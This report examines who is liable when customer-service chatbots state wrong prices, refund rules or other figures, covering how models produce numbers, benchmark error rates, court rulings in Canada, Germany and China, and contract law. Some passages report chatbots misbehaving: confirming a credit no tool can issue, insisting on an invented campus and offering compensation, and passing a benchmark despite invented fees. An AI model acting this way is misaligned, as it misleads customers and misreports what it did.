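# Who bears liability when customer-facing AI states wrong numbers

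## What wrong figures do customer-facing AI systems give, and who could be made to pay?

Customer-facing AI is software that a company uses to answer its customers in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most people call it a chatbot, and this report uses that word for voice systems too. Airlines, banks, shops and car dealers now use chatbots to answer questions that call-centre staff used to handle, and many of the answers include a number, such as a fare, the last day for returning a coat, or the monthly cost of a loan. Most recent chatbots run on a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. It can produce a plausible but false number. In this report, a wrong figure is an incorrect price, amount, rate, date or time limit that a chatbot states to a customer as fact.

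Up to three companies help produce a chatbot's answer. The deployer offers the chatbot to its customers, the vendor builds or configures it for the deployer, and the model developer trained the language model it runs on. One company can fill two roles, as when a bank builds its own chatbot on a model it rents from a developer.

### Four kinds of wrong figure

The simplest case is a quote for what the company will charge or pay. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good.

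Customer-facing AI systems also misstate rules and entitlements, such as refund windows. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such retroactive discount existed, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

A chatbot can also misstate a figure from the customer's own account. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service systems in commercial use, describes a customer who named an order from one merchant and received a report on an order from another, which had been delivered three days earlier and had no refund on record.

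The last kind of wrong figure appears in a calculation or in advice. For *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave its advice without correcting the figure. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but a bank's chatbot could make the same error.

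What makes a figure wrong depends on the kind of figure. An account balance is wrong if it differs from a record, a refund window if it differs from a written policy, and a tax allowance if it differs from the law. A company may charge what it likes, so a quoted price is wrong only if it differs from what the company meant to charge, which the customer usually cannot see. Hughes, for example, thought the offer that the dealer later revoked was reasonable.

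### How a chatbot produces a number

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. The weights preserve some of the training text, but not as a table of prices that the model can look up. If a customer asks for a refund period and the model has nothing else to work from, it outputs a period that is probable given similar texts, such as 30 days. This often works for well-known, stable facts, but it is a poor way to find one company's current terms, because the training text ends months before the customer's question and may never have included those terms.

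Ideally, the model would decline to answer in such cases, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard training and testing encourage it to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half.

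Some tests do score this way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions from business, law, health and other fields and deducts points for wrong answers. In November 2026 the best model answered 68% correctly. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", a term that is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. The lowest rate was 4%. A model with 60 right answers in 100 and a rate of 10% would have given 4 wrong answers and, partial answers aside, declined 36 questions. With a rate of 90%, it would have given 36 wrong answers.

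Few deployers rely on the model's memory alone. They commonly add retrieval, in which software splits the company's documents into passages, finds those most similar to the customer's question, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. According to Which?, the British government's tax chatbot works from more than 80,000 pages of official guidance. Retrieval supplies current terms if someone keeps the documents up to date, but it can fail in new ways. The search can return a passage that resembles the question but doesn't contain the answer, such as the refund rule for a different fare. The model can then answer anyway, an error that *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls false acceptance. The model can also miscopy a number from the right passage, drop a condition attached to it, or contradict what it told the customer two messages earlier.

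Cho and colleagues, from a Korean university and the online bank KakaoBank, had two older models answer 404 questions each in financial conversations, mostly with the right passage available. Answers with wrong or irrelevant content made up 3.5% of one model's output and 5.2% of the other's. The more common faults were in whether the models answered at all. One model mostly refused questions it had the evidence to answer, while the other mostly answered questions for which it had none. A refusal inconveniences the customer, but an unsupported answer could cause them a loss.

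A chatbot can't find a customer's balance or order status in documents, so it has to call a database or a calculator. The model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a lookup function and an order number. Ordinary software runs the request and returns a record, which the model turns into a sentence. Arithmetic and lookup are now as reliable as any other software, but the model may still request the wrong thing. In the *CARE* case, the lookup worked, but the chatbot had requested the wrong order. When the customer objected, the chatbot acknowledged in text that the customer meant a different order but still displayed a confirmation card for the wrong one.

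*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes support-desk tasks that can lead a chatbot to give a wrong figure. In one, two customer accounts look alike. In another, the chatbot is asked to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue a credit, so if the chatbot confirms it, the customer is told an amount they will never receive.

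The customer can't see how the system produced an answer, and the wording is little help in judging whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five openly available models and had human raters mark every answer for correctness and for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but a reader who used hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones would have done only slightly better than chance.

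In another version of the same experiment, Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from each question, much as a customer might ask how long there is to return "it" without naming the item. A third of the replies were requests for the missing detail. The rest were answers, and 52% of those were wrong, against 39% when the question was complete. The wrong answers contained hedges about as often as before. The questions came from public test sets, 78 on general subjects and 64 on specialist ones such as clinical medicine, and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often a bank's chatbot would be wrong. The weak link between wording and accuracy probably holds more generally. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces it partly to training in which people rate answers, because raters often prefer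 a confident answer to a hedged one.

### How often the figures are wrong

The closest thing to a field measurement is an internal test, reported by Cho and colleagues, of a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as faulty, including some that relied on outdated documents or only needed trimming. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, meaning that the documents contradicted or did not support them. If the examined answers were typical of all those flagged, an estimated 21.9% of the chatbot's answers were hallucinations. Only 22 of the 224 were number errors in the strict sense, which scales to about 2% of all answers. The true share of wrong figures is likely higher, because another 73 hallucinations were fabricated details and 65 were answers without evidence, and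 some of these presumably contained amounts or dates. The test covered one system in one country, and the model is unnamed.

Laboratory tests are more plentiful, but they measure how often models complete tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that serve customers of an invented bank. A language model plays the customer, and the chatbot must search 698 internal documents and change the right entries in the bank's database. The 97 tasks each need about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls on average. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of them at the first attempt. When the researchers gave the models the necessary documents, so that no search was needed, the best result was still only 39.7%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which runs the test on newer models, showed a top score of 51.3% at the start of December. *One Success Isn't Reliability*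 (2026) used a different set of simulated business tasks, including retail and booking, and gave each model 20 attempts per task. The best average was 66.5% in August.

The remaining half or third measures failed tasks, not wrong figures. A chatbot fails such a task if it orders the wrong replacement card, even if it quoted every fee correctly. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a chatbot passes a related airline test if the reservations database ends in the correct state and the customer has received every required fact. Compliance with the airline's policy doesn't count toward the score. The formula also has no deduction for extra statements, so a chatbot could invent a baggage fee and still pass.

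Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by examining whole conversations. They ran 15 models as airline service agents on 26 tasks, five times each, and had a language model check the transcripts for violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation, though the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. The sample is small because 24 of the original test's 50 tasks were defective. In some of them, the answer key was wrong or contradicted the airline's policy, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

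Rabanser and colleagues also measured how consistently a model performs when it repeats a task. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Every model was only modestly consistent, even though the researchers set the control for random variation to zero wherever the model allowed it. A company that asks its chatbot a question once and gets the right amount therefore has rather weak evidence that the next customer will get it too.

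Developers' own figures also warrant some caution. OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its Astra model in September 2026 and changed it to 2% within hours, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documented from archived copies of the page. None of these tests records how far off a figure was, whether a customer acted on it, or what it cost. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research on how people handle such errors and found few direct studies of company chatbots in real use.

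### Who could pay, and on what ground

A customer who spends money because of a wrong figure bears the loss unless a legal rule requires someone else to cover it. The party required to pay could be the deployer, the vendor, the model developer or an insurer that has sold one of them a policy.

Outsiders often can't tell who caused an error. If the price list was out of date, the deployer caused it. A lookup that keeps using the previous order suggests a mistake by whoever configured the system, and an invented rule suggests that the model was at least partly the cause. Sometimes the deployer wrote the falsehood. In one of the Era by Eon tasks, the company instructs the chatbot to say that a refused refund is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. Customers can also contribute to errors. In another of these tasks, a customer has written on the support ticket that an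 employee promised a full refund.

The customer normally has a contract only with the deployer, so will claim against the deployer first. The deployer's contracts with its vendor and insurer determine whether it can pass the cost on to them. Before holding anyone liable, a court has to treat the AI's output as the statement or act of a person or company, which lawyers call attribution.

Once a figure is attributed to the company, there are four main routes to liability. In contract law, the customer argues that the figure was part of an offer, which becomes a contract once the other side accepts it. The company may answer that it made a unilateral mistake, one party's error about the terms, which can undo the contract under certain conditions. Negligent misrepresentation requires no promise. It covers a false statement made without reasonable care, on which another person reasonably relies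 to their loss. Consumer statutes forbid misleading practices, meaning commercial conduct likely to deceive an average consumer and affect a purchasing decision. Sector regulation governs how companies must state certain figures, such as the cost of a loan or the full price of a flight, and a regulator can enforce those rules even if no customer sues.

The choice of route affects the amount, because the law measures loss in two ways. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a €600 washing machine comes with €150 cashback, and the customer buys it. Without that statement, they would have bought the same machine across the street for €540. Expectation loss is the amount that would leave the customer as well off as if the statement had been true. They would have paid €450 after cashback, so the loss is €150. Reliance loss is the amount that would leave them as well off as if the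 chatbot had never made the statement. They would have paid €540, so the loss is €60.

Courts usually award expectation damages for contract claims and reliance damages for negligent misrepresentation. If the shop across the street also charges €600 and the customer would have bought the machine anyway, the reliance loss is zero, so a customer who can prove only negligent misrepresentation recovers nothing, even though the chatbot's figure was wrong by €150.

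## Are a chatbot's statements the company's own?

A customer who wants money back over a wrong figure must first persuade a court that the company made the statement. This is rarely disputed when a call-centre worker gave the figure, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Some companies have argued that a chatbot's answers are not their statements, because a chatbot is not a person and so can't be an employee, and nobody at the company chooses the wording of each answer. Courts in Canada and Germany rejected that argument. A Chinese court accepted a version of it, but the defendant there was a different kind of company and the user could not prove any loss.

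### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Lawyers outside British Columbia still start from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In October 2026, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha drew on it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* when considering whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements.

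Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket on 16 November, both at full fare, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline refused the refund.

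Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. That argument would presumably have covered its telephone staff too. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute that claim to the airline itself. Rivers held, in a single paragraph, that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply.

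Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which in Canada has five elements. First, the airline must have owed the customer a duty of care, and Rivers found one in their relationship as service provider and consumer. Second, the statement must have been untrue, inaccurate or misleading, which was clear from the website's bereavement page. Third, the airline must have made the statement negligently. Fourth, the customer must have reasonably relied on it. Rivers accepted that Moffatt did, because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Fifth, the reliance must have caused a loss, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare.

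Rivers's reasoning on negligence is thin. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care because it could not explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot, so he never learned how it worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have just displayed text that an employee had written.

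If an employee writes a false refund rule into a chatbot's script, every customer who asks about refunds will read it, and one check against the fare policy would reveal the mistake. A language model might state the rule correctly a thousand times and then get it wrong. That difference could matter a good deal in the next case, because the company could show a tribunal its test results and safeguards and argue that it had taken reasonable care despite the wrong answer. Air Canada offered no such evidence, so Rivers did not have to decide how much care is enough. *Moffatt* is good authority for attributing a chatbot's statements to the company, but much weaker authority for making a company pay for every wrong figure.

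The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that govern its tickets, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers treated the contractual defence as unproven. A company that files the relevant terms might do better. The decision also does not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with the customer acting without a lawyer and an employee representing the airline. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, from the Canadian Bar Association, concluded that small claims court probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

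### What Moffatt lost

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. To calculate the damages, he needed to know what the bereavement fare would have been. An Air Canada agent had told Moffatt by telephone that it was about C$380 each way. The airline knew its own fares but offered no other figure, so Rivers inferred that the actual fare would not have helped its case. He then added charges and taxes to the C$380, because Moffatt would also have had to pay those on a cheaper ticket. The decision lists every component of the calculation.

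| Amount in C$ | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | 695.00 | 681.00 | 1,376.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
| Tax | 37.86 | 97.26 | 135.12 |
| **Total paid** | **794.98** | **845.38** | **1,640.36** |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 | 760.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
| Tax | 22.11 | 58.13 | 80.24 |
| **Total at the bereavement fare** | **464.23** | **505.25** | **969.48** |
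| **Difference** | **330.75** | **340.13** | **670.88** |

These sums do not match the award because the decision mistakenly puts the total paid at C$1,630.36 and the first flight at the bereavement fare at C$474.23. Each error reduced the award by C$10, so Moffatt should have received C$670.88. Moffatt had added up the tickets correctly and claimed an overpayment of C$880.36, which is C$1,640.36 less two fares of C$380, but Rivers wrongly reduced that figure to C$870.36.

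Rivers set out to award reliance loss, which for a purchase he took to be the price paid less the market value. He treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, which is odd because the discount was a concession to grieving relatives and the market price was the full fare.

Moffatt's expectation loss was C$670.88, the refund Moffatt would have received after paying full fare if the chatbot's statement had been true. The reliance loss depends on what Moffatt would have done otherwise. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have taken a last-minute flight at full fare. Moffatt would then have kept C$1,640.36 but missed the trip. Moffatt was willing to fly for about C$969 but not for C$1,640, so the trip was worth between those amounts, and the reliance loss was between zero and C$671. Apart from the slips in arithmetic, the award is at the top of that range.

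A different account of the facts would support the full amount. Air Canada did grant bereavement fares to passengers who asked in time. If the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt might have asked before the first flight and paid the lower price, in which case the reliance loss and the expectation loss would both be C$670.88. Rivers made no finding on this. The tribunal therefore named the reliance measure but awarded what amounts to expectation loss. It could do so easily only because the discount existed. If a chatbot states a discount that the company has never offered, the customer could not have obtained it by asking earlier, and a court would have to choose between the measures.

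### Autonomy and the black box in Germany

German courts ruled on simpler software before they ruled on a chatbot. In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel decided a case about an online service that gathered notices from official registers and automatically published information on companies. The software matched a notice to the wrong company, and the service reported that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that it had played no part in the automated process. The court held it directly responsible because it had deliberately chosen to use its own software to answer searches about companies.

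The Oberlandesgericht Hamm, a higher regional court, took the same view of an AI chatbot on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on its website answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments, titles that do not exist. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the rest of the website had never claimed that they had. A consumer association sued to stop the claims.

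These were false statements about a qualification, not wrong figures, but the court's reasoning on attribution would apply equally to a price.

Aesthetify argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's replies, because it calculated probable answers autonomously within the framework set for it and nobody controlled the individual replies. The company added that nobody could establish why the error had occurred, and that the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these might have caused it. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained nothing false about the two doctors.

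Under the German Unfair Competition Act, the association had to show that the answers were a commercial practice of Aesthetify's, which the Act defines as a person's "conduct". The judges read this word broadly to include the use of technical tools. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, about a program that drew up contracts from a user's inputs. That court had treated the finished contract as the act of the company behind the program, although no human took part in producing it. The judges in Hamm acknowledged that the program assembled clauses that people had written in advance, and that the chatbot perhaps did not. They saw no legal difference, because the human decision that counted was to put this chatbot on the website in this configuration, and Aesthetify and its contractor had made it.

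The judges rejected the "black box" argument in the same way. The company still chose to use the system, even though nobody can trace how it reached a particular answer.

The judges did require the company to have enough influence over the chatbot. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then had the contractor add an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from the output. The false claims stopped. In the judges' view, this proved that the chatbot was only a technical means of communication and that Aesthetify had sufficient control over it.

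Aesthetify's filter for one word, added after a complaint, shows that the company could control an error it knew about. It is weaker evidence of control over errors that nobody has reported yet. The filter presumably also blocks true statements, because Aesthetify had employed doctors who did hold specialist titles. A shop could not deal with wrong prices this way, because it can hardly ban numbers from its chatbot's answers. It would have to check each number against a record. But the finding of control also rests on Aesthetify's decisions about what the chatbot was for and what material it worked from, and a shop makes those decisions too.

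Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers and so had breached no duty to check them. The court replied that such duties apply to companies that create a risk of wrongdoing by others, such as an online marketplace whose sellers break the law. The chatbot was not a separate party, so Aesthetify had committed the infringement itself and foreseeability did not matter.

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability did require a duty to check. How much a company must do under such a duty depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the company gains from the activity, and how much effort prevention takes. Aesthetify knew that people considering cosmetic procedures want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, since it had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. It should therefore have expected users to ask,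 and expected that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The repair had been easy, so Aesthetify could reasonably have made it before launching the chatbot. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

This alternative reasoning may be more useful than the main ruling to customers given wrong figures, because claims for damages often do depend on fault. A company can easily foresee that customers will ask what something costs or how long they have to return it. The argument carries over less well on the effort needed, because a missing qualification is a single fact, while an airline has thousands of fares that change constantly. A court that followed Hamm would have to ask what it costs to connect the chatbot to those fares reliably.

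The court issued an injunction barring Aesthetify from repeating the claims, and each culpable breach could cost the company up to €250,000. Aesthetify also had to pay the costs of the case and €260 plus interest for the association's warning letter. It had already repaired the chatbot, but under German law the risk of repetition normally ends only when the company signs an undertaking with a penalty attached, which Aesthetify had refused to do. No patient received anything, and the association did not have to show that the chatbot had misled any specific person. The court also rejected the suggestion that consumers know to double-check what a chatbot tells them.

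According to the German law firm Härting, the ruling treats a chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The judges in Hamm gave leave to appeal, so the Federal Court of Justice may yet disagree. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June, and the higher court appears not to have ruled by early December. In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article for insurance intermediaries, still cited Hamm as the ruling that makes companies responsible for what their chatbots say.

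### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot app about admissions to a university, and the app described a campus that does not exist. When the user objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After the user pasted in details from the university's website, the app acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the app.

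The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The judgment dates from December 2025 at the latest, not January 2026 as Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes. The court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The court had not released the text when they wrote in February. The fullest account is in a legal newspaper from the province, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

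A binding promise in Chinese law requires an expression of intent, which only a person or an organisation can make. The court held that an AI system is neither and can't act as a company's messenger, agent or representative. It accepted that a company might express its own intent through software, but found that this company had not used the model to set or convey any promise of compensation and had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. The court also found that general social attitudes and business custom did not yet give a user good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.

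This left the claim that the false information itself had caused harm. The user wanted the court to hold the company liable without fault, as a manufacturer can be for a defective product. The court classified the app as a service and required proof of fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use to test its quality against, that false information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that the provider can neither foresee nor control what the model will generate. It added that strict liability might hold back the industry. A judge of the court also warned in the newspaper of a "chilling effect" on innovation.

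The company had a strict duty regarding content that the law prohibits, but for accuracy it only had to take the technical measures that were usual in the industry and tell users clearly that the output might be wrong. The court found that it had done both, since it used retrieval to make the answers more accurate and put notices in the app.

The user's case would have failed even without these findings. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that a user must prove both fault and actual harm. He said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply to the university and that he had spent money on checking facts and pursuing his claim, but he offered no evidence of either. The court concluded that the invented campus had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

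### Do the rulings conflict?

DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, counts the Hamm judgment among the early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like static content. In *Moffatt*, Rivers likewise saw no difference between a web page and a chatbot's reply. Most of the apparent conflict with the Hangzhou ruling disappears if we imagine each court deciding the other's case.

The Chinese user would also have lost in British Columbia, because damage is one of the five elements of negligent misrepresentation and he could show none. If Moffatt had sued an airline in Hangzhou, he could have proved his loss with two tickets and linked the false statement to their purchase. Fault would also look different. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain that the Hangzhou court did not expect the company to check every answer because a general-purpose app receives unpredictable questions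 on every subject. An airline's chatbot answers questions about the airline, which wrote the refund rule itself and has it on file. Ivy Liang similarly concludes from the Chinese cases that companies with more control and more commercial benefit will face a stricter duty. A Chinese court could therefore apply the Hangzhou test in full and still hold the airline liable.

The reasons for refusing to enforce the promise also apply less strongly to a chatbot that a company installs to tell customers its terms. A model developer does not run a chat app to make compensation offers, and a user who has just caught the app in a mistake has little reason to believe one. A company that installs a chatbot to tell customers its terms is at least trying to use it to convey what the company intends, and customers have much better reason to rely on the answer.

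Hamm is harder to compare because the association wanted an injunction and so did not have to prove that anyone had lost money. An injunction against a false claim places little burden on an honest company. Judges may be more willing to attribute statements to a company when it would have to stop making them than when it would have to pay everyone who believed them.

Some disagreement remains. The Hangzhou court held in general terms that an AI system can't be a company's messenger, and another Chinese court could apply that as easily to a shop's chatbot as to a chat app. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that language models sometimes make things up and nobody can predict exactly when. The Hangzhou court treated this as a reason to ask less of the provider. The Hamm court found that it made no difference to attribution, and in its alternative reasoning counted it against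 the company, which should have known that its chatbot might hallucinate. Retrieval helped the Chinese company show that it had taken care, but Aesthetify lost even though its chatbot also drew on a database of the company's own texts.

None of the three courts had to decide whether a price quoted by a shop's own chatbot binds the shop. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a rule, Aesthetify's misdescribed two doctors, and the promise in the Chinese case came from an app that was not selling anything related to it.

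### Later rulings and two American statutes

Most of the other recent rulings on AI statements concern people or organisations that an AI system described falsely. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable after Grok falsely stated that a German association received government funding (OECD, 2026, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*). In October, Schebitz (2026) reported in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that the Regional Court of Aachen had issued an interim order against Google over false claims about a senior hospital doctor in its AI search mode. A Munich court had ruled in June that Google is itself responsible for its AI summaries (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). These judgments make it harder for any company to deny responsibility for what its system generates. But *Moffatt*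 is still the case to cite when a customer has spent money because of a wrong figure, since the claimants in these cases were not such customers.

Two American states have passed laws against the defence that the AI, rather than the company, was responsible. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 applies to the consumer protection laws that the state's consumer agency enforces. A company accused of breaking one of them can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, covers civil claims for harm more generally. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover the deployer, the vendor and the model developer.

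Both statutes remove one defence to existing claims rather than giving the customer a new claim. Judging by *Moffatt* and Hamm, courts were inclined to reject that defence anyway. The California law leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under that law, Aesthetify could not have argued that its chatbot acted on its own, but it could still have argued that nobody could have foreseen the false answers. Air Canada could still have argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, and Moffatt would still have had to prove all five elements of the claim.

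## Does a price quoted by a chatbot bind the company?

Even if a customer shows that a chatbot's statement was the company's own, the price binds the company only if the statement was an offer and the customer accepted it before the company withdrew it. No court seems to have ruled on whether a price from a company's own chatbot meets these conditions. The best guides are older contract cases, the statutes on contracts made by machines, and a few disputes that ended without a judgment.

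### When a price is an offer

An offer must show that the person making it intends to be bound, and most advertised prices don't show this. Courts in England and other common-law countries usually treat a price on a shelf or a web page as an invitation to bargain. The customer makes the offer, and the company can accept or refuse it. According to Legally India's *E-retailing and pricing mistakes*, in most online sales the customer makes an offer by submitting an order with card details, and the seller accepts by confirming the order. A shop that notices a wrong price before confirming can therefore usually refuse the order.

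The rule protects sellers from unlimited demand. If a wrong price on a web page were an offer, a shop with ten coats could have contracts with a thousand people and have to break 990 of them. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, considered this problem when it drafted the *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007). Under article 11, a proposal open to everyone who visits a website is only an invitation, unless it clearly shows that the seller intends to be bound. Some legal writers had argued that prices on websites that take orders automatically should be offers for as long as stocks last, because these sites lead buyers to think they have a deal. UNCITRAL rejected this, partly because many sellers already stated on their websites that the prices did not bind them.

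Article 11 covers only proposals that are not addressed to specific people, so a chatbot's reply to one customer arguably falls outside it. The convention would not decide a shopper's case, because it excludes purchases for personal or household use, but its distinction is sensible. A message that gives one customer a price for one item is more like a letter than a poster, and a letter can easily be an offer. Unlimited demand is still a concern, because a chatbot can send the same wrong price to thousands of people in an afternoon. This matters least when there is only one item to sell, such as a particular used car.

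Even a price given in a personal reply may be only information. In *Harvey v Facey* (1893), would-be buyers telegraphed a man in Jamaica to ask whether he would sell a property and what his lowest cash price was. He replied that the lowest price was £900, and they agreed to buy at that price. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from British colonies, found no contract because he had stated his price without saying whether he would sell.

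Many chatbot quotes are probably statements of price rather than offers, as when a customer asks what a flight costs and the chatbot answers "£120". The case for an offer is much stronger if the chatbot says it can book seat 14C for £120 and asks whether to go ahead, because the customer then only has to say yes.

### Contracts without a human

Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a company's program can form a contract with an individual even if nobody at the company decided to make the offer. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The act is a template for state laws by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

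Section 14 leaves it to ordinary contract law to decide whether something a program displays is an offer and what effect a mistake has. The one way it describes of forming a contract is for the individual to take an action, such as clicking "buy", that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will make the program complete the deal. A chat often contains no such action, because many chatbots can quote a price but can't take an order. Typing "deal" to one of them doesn't complete a purchase. The lack of such an action doesn't defeat the customer's claim, because the section allows for other ways of forming a contract, but it lets the company argue that the chat was only a preliminary to the sale.

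Article 12 of the UN convention similarly provides that a contract in international trade between businesses is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the program did. Both texts were written for programs that follow fixed instructions, although the American drafters foresaw that AI might one day allow programs to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left the courts to adapt the law.

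Kern, in a paper on AI in international contracts, argues that the older UN texts do not deal with autonomous actions by AI. In July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. It expressly covers systems whose output is not fully predictable, and the guide mentions interactive chatbots as one use. The Model Law can also apply to consumer sales, subject to consumer protection law.

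Under article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute a system's output. If they have not, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system for the purpose in question. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a shop's chatbot, all three factors point to the shop rather than the vendor, even if the vendor runs the software. Article 7 also rules out the defence that the output was unexpected. The article covers only attribution and leaves the legal consequences to other rules.

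### When the output surprises the company

One of those rules is article 8, which countries may include or leave out. By default, a company bears the risk of its system's output. Under article 8, however, the customer can't rely on the output if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot offers a €900 sofa for €90. The shop could probably meet the first condition by showing that it had no reason to expect a price of €90 for this sofa, because under the guide, courts should consider the particular action and the circumstances at the time. This is so even though the shop could hardly claim to be surprised that a language model sometimes gets a price wrong, and the judges in Hamm thought a company should expect its chatbot to hallucinate.

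The outcome would then depend on whether the customer should have recognised the mistake. Someone who had just seen the sofa on the same website for €900 should have realised that the shop did not mean to sell it for €90, but a customer who arrived through an advertisement for a clearance sale might reasonably have believed the price. If the chatbot had said €810, few customers would have had reason to doubt it, and the shop would have to honour an otherwise valid contract.

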